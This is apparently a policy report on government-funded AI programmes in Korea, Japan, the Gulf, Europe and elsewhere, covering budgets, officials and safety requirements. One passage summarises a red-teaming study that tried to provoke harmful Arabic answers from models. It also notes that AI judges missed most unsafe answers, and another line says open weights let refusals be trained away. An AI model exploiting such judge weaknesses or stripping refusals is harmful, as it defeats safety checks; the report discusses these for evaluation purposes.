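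Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, after cutting 6.4 trillion won from projects under a new Future Response Fund (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The 4.7 trillion won for frontier AI was the government's request, so the approved amount may differ; the ministry's final budget should show it. The ministry had intended to open the call as soon as the budget passed and to choose where to invest around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

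The contest's final, which the ministry first planned for the end of 2026, is now also due in February. The ministry will choose two winners from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and in October it was still discussing the criteria with them. Ryu confirmed that there would be two winners but had not decided whether to support them as originally promised. They will not join the frontier programme automatically, though he is considering giving them some advantage. A winner could therefore still miss out on the much larger frontier award at about the same time.

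### Safety in the Korean contest

Safety is a small part of the selection. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, runs a benchmark worth 15 of the 100 points. It covers mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If these seven areas count equally, safety is worth about two points. All four teams scored between 12.7 and 13.4 on the whole benchmark, so safety is unlikely to have decided which teams advanced.

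The ministry also praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). LG had the highest expert mark, but by only 0.2 points. Originality matters far more, because a team that fails the minimum standard for it is eliminated whatever its score. The marking scheme that the ministry explained in August has no equivalent minimum for dangerous behaviour. The originality check has an "ethical" part, but this concerns transparency and open-source licences.

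Bae and Ryu mostly talk about safety as a matter of national security. Bae argues that South Korea needs a frontier model to deal with cybersecurity threats, and Ryu calls such a model a strategic asset. Both worry about what other people's AI might do, but a Korean model that could defend against those threats could probably also cause some of them. Neither has explained who would test it before release.

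Lee Hae-min has more of a record on regulation. In a statement on taking the presidential post, she listed the AI Basic Act among the laws she had helped pass, according to 정 (2026), in *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다 [정종오의 질문과답]*. The act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on developers of the models trained with the most computing power. These duties may matter more for the frontier programme than a benchmark worth two points.

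### GENIAC: many projects in Japan

Japan's broad programme is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sets the policy and subsidises the computing. NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, runs the calls for proposals and announces the winners. METI's AI Industry Strategy Office is in charge of the programme, and Takuya Watanabe was the office's director in July 2025. Ryosei Akazawa became METI minister that October.

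GENIAC has had four cycles. Developers worked on the first three from February to August 2024, October 2024 to April 2025, and August 2025 to March 2026. METI and NEDO announced the fourth cycle's 16 projects on 4 June, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). The programme separately added nine projects on preparing industrial data for AI and two on models that control vehicles, drones and ships.

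In the third cycle, Rakuten was building a Japanese language model, Direava a model to assist surgeons, and AIdeaLab a video generator for anime, according to METI's *GENIAC 3rd Cohort Kicks Off, Advancing Japan's Generative AI Ecosystem* (2025). Nomura Research Institute planned to build finance models on several existing open-source models to avoid depending on any one of them. South Korea's originality rule would not have allowed that. For a bank that wants to avoid dependence on one supplier, the Japanese approach is cheaper and may work just as well.

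At the launch of that cycle, Watanabe said Japan should balance innovation with economic impact and pursue frontier AI. He did not mention safety. METI's announcement of the current 16 projects includes no safety condition and no role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024. One company in the third cycle, NABLAS, was developing a tool to detect deepfakes and false claims by AI models, but as with the British fund, this does not replace testing every model.

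### Noetra and Japan's public research

Japan is trying to concentrate its effort in Noetra, led by Hironobu Tamba, who has also run SB Intuitions, the SoftBank company that builds Japanese language models. Funding commitments total about 1 trillion yen through fiscal 2030, including about 390 billion yen for this fiscal year, which ends in March 2027. Because these are commitments, we would want to see the conditions for later payments, and whether any of them requires an outside safety test.

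Two public projects give researchers an alternative to the companies. LLM-jp, which Sadao Kurohashi of the National Institute of Informatics launched in 2023, builds Japanese models and publishes their weights, training data and code, so outsiders can examine how training shaped the models' behaviour. The other is the ABCI supercomputer, which belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Its current version opened in January 2025 with about 6,000 Nvidia chips, when Kazuhiko Ishimura was the institute's president.

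### Many developers or one

The case for concentrating resources is strongest for frontier models. Ten teams with 1,000 chips each cannot train what one team could train with 10,000 in the same time, and each has to collect similar data. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, says that if South Korea gets a frontier model, companies and public bodies will probably use it instead of the contest's models. He doubts the contest would then be worth continuing.

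Bae replies that industry does not always need the largest model, and that cost, speed and security matter as well. *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (서, 2026) reports a Facebook post from late September in which he said that the government had designed a knockout contest partly because it was short of chips. He said the government should now think less about whom to eliminate and more about how to help more developers grow. This is hard to reconcile with Ryu's argument for putting resources in one place. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was blunter about the change of plan. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that "What was lacking was our strategy."

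We think the contest's results are the best argument for keeping some competition. A government choosing one developer in June 2025 would probably have missed Motif, which was not among the original five. In January 2026 it would have chosen LG, and in August either SK Telecom, based on total marks, or Motif, based on the global index. The contest also eliminated Motif, so the value of competition depends on how well the entries are marked. But six months of chips for three teams costs less than 3% of the proposed frontier budget, which seems a reasonable price for finding out which developers are good. Duplicated work by scarce engineers may be a more serious problem than the money.

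Japan has fewer alternatives if Noetra fails. Many of GENIAC's projects are specialised, and a model for surgery or anime could not replace Noetra's general model. That makes it more important for METI to pay Noetra in stages and to be willing to stop the payments.

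## State companies, public laboratories and shared computers: the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere

Japan's government had to choose an organisation outside the state, Noetra. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia build AI largely through companies that members of their ruling families chair, so the same people often make policy and run the business. European governments rely more on public laboratories and on supercomputers that several countries buy together.

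### Who does what in the UAE

Omar Al Olama has been the UAE's Minister of State for AI since October 2017, and his duties are mainly to bring AI into government and promote the digital economy, according to the UAE Government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO*. He is not the most powerful person in the programme. He still held the post in July 2026, when he told a UN meeting in Geneva that countries should move from regulation to governing AI's impact and outcomes, and concentrate less on individual models. Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN* (2026) also reports that the UAE plans to use agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in half of government operations within two years. His advice is hard to accept because a government that does this will depend heavily on how individual models behave. Sheikh Mansour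 bin Zayed, the vice president, chairs the federal council for AI and development, according to the Dubai Media Office.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed has more control over the funding and the computers. He is the president's brother and national security adviser, and he chairs both a sovereign wealth fund and G42, the country's main AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also chairs Abu Dhabi's AI and advanced technology council, whose members include G42's chief executive (The National, 2025). The council created the investment company MGX in 2024, with G42 as a founding partner (UAE Embassy, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Tahnoon chairs MGX too, and led its February 2026 board meeting (Sharjah24, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026*, 2026).

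Three organisations develop most of the models.

- **G42.** Peng Xiao is group chief executive, and still had that title in October 2026, when he argued that the UAE could export intelligence instead of energy (Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). G42 helped build the Arabic model Jais.
- **The Technology Innovation Institute (TII).** Najwa Aaraj is chief executive of this Abu Dhabi government laboratory, according to Technology Innovation Institute's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj*. Hakim Hacid leads its work on the open-weight Falcon models, according to Inc. Arabia's *Gamechangers*. TII's parent body committed $300 million to a foundation for Falcon in 2024.
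- **Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).** Eric Xing is president. Its K2 Horizon models, released in September 2026, come with their weights, code and training data. Xing told The National (2026) that such technology should be "built with the world, not kept from it."

### One chair for the state and the company

Tahnoon's posts allow him to arrange the policy, capital and diplomacy for a data centre himself, whereas in Britain it can be unclear which department owns a fund. But few people are in a position to refuse him. If G42 wanted a weaker safety rule, Tahnoon, who chairs the company, would be asking a council that he also chairs.

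The arrangement also makes conflicts of interest hard for outsiders to judge. Four days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a $500 million investment in World Liberty Financial, a Trump family crypto company. Both also held top positions at G42, according to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*. The US later agreed to let G42 have advanced AI chips. World Liberty said it was completely false that the deal had anything to do with chips, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The timing doesn't prove a link, but the question would be easier to answer if different people held these posts.

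G42, the UAE's national champion, can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 2027, unless it changes its structure, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*. Its executives have nevertheless held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which one analyst saw as a way to keep that access. If the sale goes ahead, G42 would be mostly foreign-owned and harder to describe as sovereign.

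Outsiders can't easily total the UAE's public spending on AI. The largest recent figure is a private investment of $15.2 billion by Microsoft, which G42's board highlighted in its review of 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board.

G42 has gone further on safety than many state-backed developers. In February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Safety Framework, developed with the outside groups SaferAI and METR, according to G42. The framework covers biological risks, cybersecurity and autonomous operation (The National, 2025). Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, led the board that oversees the framework when it began. The other members G42 named were its general counsel and its heads of technology risk and responsible AI (G42). The framework is a real internal rule, but all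 four of these members worked for the company, and it would be a stronger safeguard if an outsider could block a release.

### SDAIA, ALLaM and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia moved its model work from a government agency to a company. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) created ALLaM, a family of Arabic language models. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched HUMAIN, a company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He is prime minister and chairs both the company and the fund, according to Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025). HUMAIN absorbed SDAIA's model team and took over ALLaM (Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*).

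Tareq Amin is HUMAIN's chief executive, as the communications ministry confirmed in January 2026 (MCIT (2026)). Abdullah Alghamdi is SDAIA's president. In September he hosted a UNESCO forum on AI ethics and called on countries to work together (Hassan (2026), in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*). Separating SDAIA from HUMAIN should make it easier for SDAIA to criticise models, since it no longer builds them, but both still answer to the crown prince.

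Amin acknowledges ALLaM's limits. He told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that it used about 4,000 chips, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. He now wants HUMAIN to be a neutral marketplace for open models, and relies on open weights to protect Saudi Arabia if a foreign government cuts off access. One result is humain-m3, an Arabic model that HUMAIN commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*.

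HUMAIN has not disclosed how much public money it has received, but Amin's targets allow a rough estimate. He wants to build 3 gigawatts of data centres and puts the industry's cost at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, which comes to $33 billion to $36 billion. He wants shareholders to provide 30% and outside financiers the rest. The shareholders' part would be about $10 billion to $11 billion, much of it presumably from the PIF. The estimate probably excludes the cost of most of the chips. Blackstone, an American investment firm, has committed $3 billion.

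Amin did not discuss safety in that interview, but HUMAIN has said it would release humain-m3's weights only after completing safety training and alignment (GDN Online). That is the right order for an open-weight model, though HUMAIN did not name an outside tester.

Outside tests of ALLaM are limited. Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, tried to provoke harmful answers from seven models in Arabic. An older, small version of ALLaM answered safely 58% of the time, behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 54%. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, tested the larger version that HUMAIN uses, but used only 23 prompts and had AI models judge the answers. That method may be unreliable, since GPT-4o caught only about 22% of the unsafe answers when Abed and colleagues used it as a judge.

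### Who decides on Europe's shared computers

The people named from here on held their posts in 2025, unless another date appears. Sweden, Brazil and other countries have held elections since, so some of these people may have left office.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, is the politician responsible at EU level. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in Luxembourg. Anders Dam Jensen, its executive director since 2020, manages the calls and contracts. A governing board makes the big decisions. The Commission has half the votes and the countries share the other half, so neither side can act alone. A national computing centre runs each machine.

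EuroHPC also selects the AI Factories, supercomputing centres that offer start-ups and researchers computing time, data and technical help. It had chosen 19 by October 2025. Gigafactories are much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each and private companies as investors. An informal call in 2025 drew 76 non-binding expressions of interest from 16 countries.

Virkkunen also oversees the AI Office, which enforces EU law on general-purpose models. She therefore both promotes a domestic industry and supervises the people who check it, as Kanishka Narayan does in Britain.

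### How much of InvestAI is public money

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, announced InvestAI in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion. Private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this. InvestAI would supply the other €50 billion, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, so public money could make up at most a quarter of the total.

The real share is smaller because the gigafactory fund depends on private investors. The EU can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital costs if the host countries at least match it. For a €4 billion site, in the middle of the Commission's early estimates, the EU would pay at most €680 million. If the host countries paid the same, companies would have to provide the remaining €2.64 billion. Five such sites would use the whole €20 billion, with €6.8 billion coming from taxpayers, half of it from the EU budget. Host countries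 can pay more, and some may have to if private investors lose interest.

The other €30 billion is harder to trace. Some of it would come from existing EU programmes, so adding it to those programmes' budgets would count some money twice.

### European models and the machines behind them

OpenEuroLLM is the main attempt at a joint European model. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company Silo AI co-led it when it began in February 2025. It has 20 partner organisations and a budget of €37.4 million over three years, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme. South Korea spends roughly twice OpenEuroLLM's total budget on chips for three teams for six months, although OpenEuroLLM can apply separately for EuroHPC computing time. The partners promised to publish their data, code and test results.

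**France** has a public supercomputer near Paris, Jean Zay, which belongs to the national research system and gained about 1,450 Nvidia H100 chips in a €40 million extension. Philippe Lavocat headed GENCI, the agency that pays for such machines. Anne Le Hénanff became the minister for AI in October 2025. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a private company that makes France's best-known models and is partly owned by the state investment bank Bpifrance. In 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for French AI, mainly from private and foreign investors, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and France has a national institute for AI evaluation and security.

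**Germany** hosts JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer (able to perform a billion billion calculations a second), at the Jülich research centre. The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost about €500 million, half from EuroHPC and half from the federal and state governments. Thomas Lippert led the supercomputing centre, and Dorothee Bär is the research minister. A consortium led by the Fraunhofer research institutes built Teuken, an earlier open-weight model in all 24 official EU languages, with about €14 million of federal money. Its developers put more effort into language coverage than into tests for dangerous abilities.

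**Spain** trains its ALIA models at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center under Mateo Valero, and Óscar López is the minister for digital transformation. The developers released the largest model, with 40 billion parameters, as a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. They stated this openly, but whoever builds on the model has to do the safety work. Spain also has a national agency for supervising AI.

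### What Apertus discloses

The Swiss federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich led the work. The wider Swiss AI Initiative has about 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities' budget, plus time on the Alps supercomputer.

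The developers published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded websites from the training data if the owners had refused AI crawlers, even if the refusal came after the text was collected. They also changed the training method so the model memorises less text word for word, and offered users a filter to remove personal data from its answers.

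This lets an outsider check where a behaviour came from, which is nearly impossible with a commercial model. It is weaker on dangerous abilities. The team ran its own tests on bias and harmful requests and published the results, and others can repeat the tests. Anyone can also download the weights and train the refusals away.

European law requires little more of a model this size. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and requires extra testing, once its training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Training calculations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Apertus, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 63% of the threshold. ALIA's largest model is further below it. The threshold is sensible for models far from the frontier, but it means that most of Europe's publicly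 built models are not subject to the strictest tests. Models trained at a gigafactory could soon exceed it.

### Other national programmes

The years in this table show when a person held the post or when a government announced the money. "None found" means no published position specific to the programme.

| Programme | Person answerable | Developer or operator | Public money | Position on safety |
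|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Evan Solomon, AI minister (2025) | Cohere and public computing centres, among others | C$2 billion over five years (2024) | Separate safety institute with C$50 million; Solomon favours light regulation |
| United States: NAIRR, shared computing for researchers | Katie Antypas, National Science Foundation (2025) | National Science Foundation with company partners | Up to $35 million for an operations centre (2025) | Early awards favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI |
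| United States: Genesis Mission, AI for science | Chris Wright, energy secretary; Darío Gil, mission director (2025) | National laboratories | Over $320 million in first awards (2025) | Founding order requires security controls and vetting of users |
| Singapore: SEA-LION | Josephine Teo, digital minister (2025) | AI Singapore | S$70 million (2023) | National safety institute; developer tests safety in regional languages |
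| Taiwan: TAIDE | Wu Cheng-wen, science minister (2025) | National Science and Technology Council | About $7.4 million (2023) | Aims at trustworthy answers; separate state evaluation centre |
| Indonesia: Sahabat-AI | Meutya Hafid, digital minister (2025) | Indosat and GoTo | None found; companies lead it | None found; national ethics guidance is voluntary |
| Malaysia: sovereign AI cloud and ILMU | Gobind Singh Deo, digital minister (2025) | YTL AI Labs builds ILMU | RM2 billion for the cloud (2026 budget) | None found; national guidelines are voluntary |
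| Thailand: ThaiLLM | Chaichanok Chidchob, digital minister (2025) | Big Data Institute and partners | No separate total found | None found; national guidance is voluntary |
| Vietnam: national AI programme | Nguyen Manh Hung, science minister (2025) | Viettel, FPT and others | No separate total found | AI law of December 2025 sets duties according to risk |
| Brazil: national AI plan | Luciana Santos, science minister (2025) | National scientific computing laboratory, among others | R$23 billion over 2024–2028 | None found; a wider AI bill passed the Senate in 2024 |
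| Nigeria: N-ATLaS | Bosun Tijani, digital minister (2025) | Awarri with government agencies | No separate total found | None found |
| Sweden: MIMER AI Factory | Erik Slottner, minister for digital policy (2025) | Linköping University and partners | No separate total found; an official commission proposed SEK 12.5 billion for AI generally (2024) | None found beyond EU law |
| Netherlands: GPT-NL | Selmar Smit, TNO research institute (2025) | TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute | €13.5 million (2023) | Emphasises lawful, documented training data |
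| Poland: PLLuM | Krzysztof Gawkowski, digital minister (2025) | Universities and the state institute NASK | PLN 14.5 million, then PLN 19 million | Developers trained it to avoid harmful answers |
| Greece: Pharos AI Factory | Dimitris Papastergiou, digital minister (2025) | GRNET, the state research network | About €30 million, shared with the EU | Helps users comply with EU law; no model tests found |

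The budgets are not directly comparable. Brazil's R$23 billion covers everything from supercomputers to training courses, while the Dutch €13.5 million pays for one model.

Several of the cheaper programmes adapt a foreign model. TAIDE and N-ATLaS started from versions of Llama, made by the American company Meta, and AI Singapore built a recent SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen. No one abroad can cut off access to a downloaded copy, but the government using it has no say over whether the next version will be open. The adapted model also inherits the original developer's safety training, which tuning for local languages can weaken, so it needs fresh tests in the languages its users speak.
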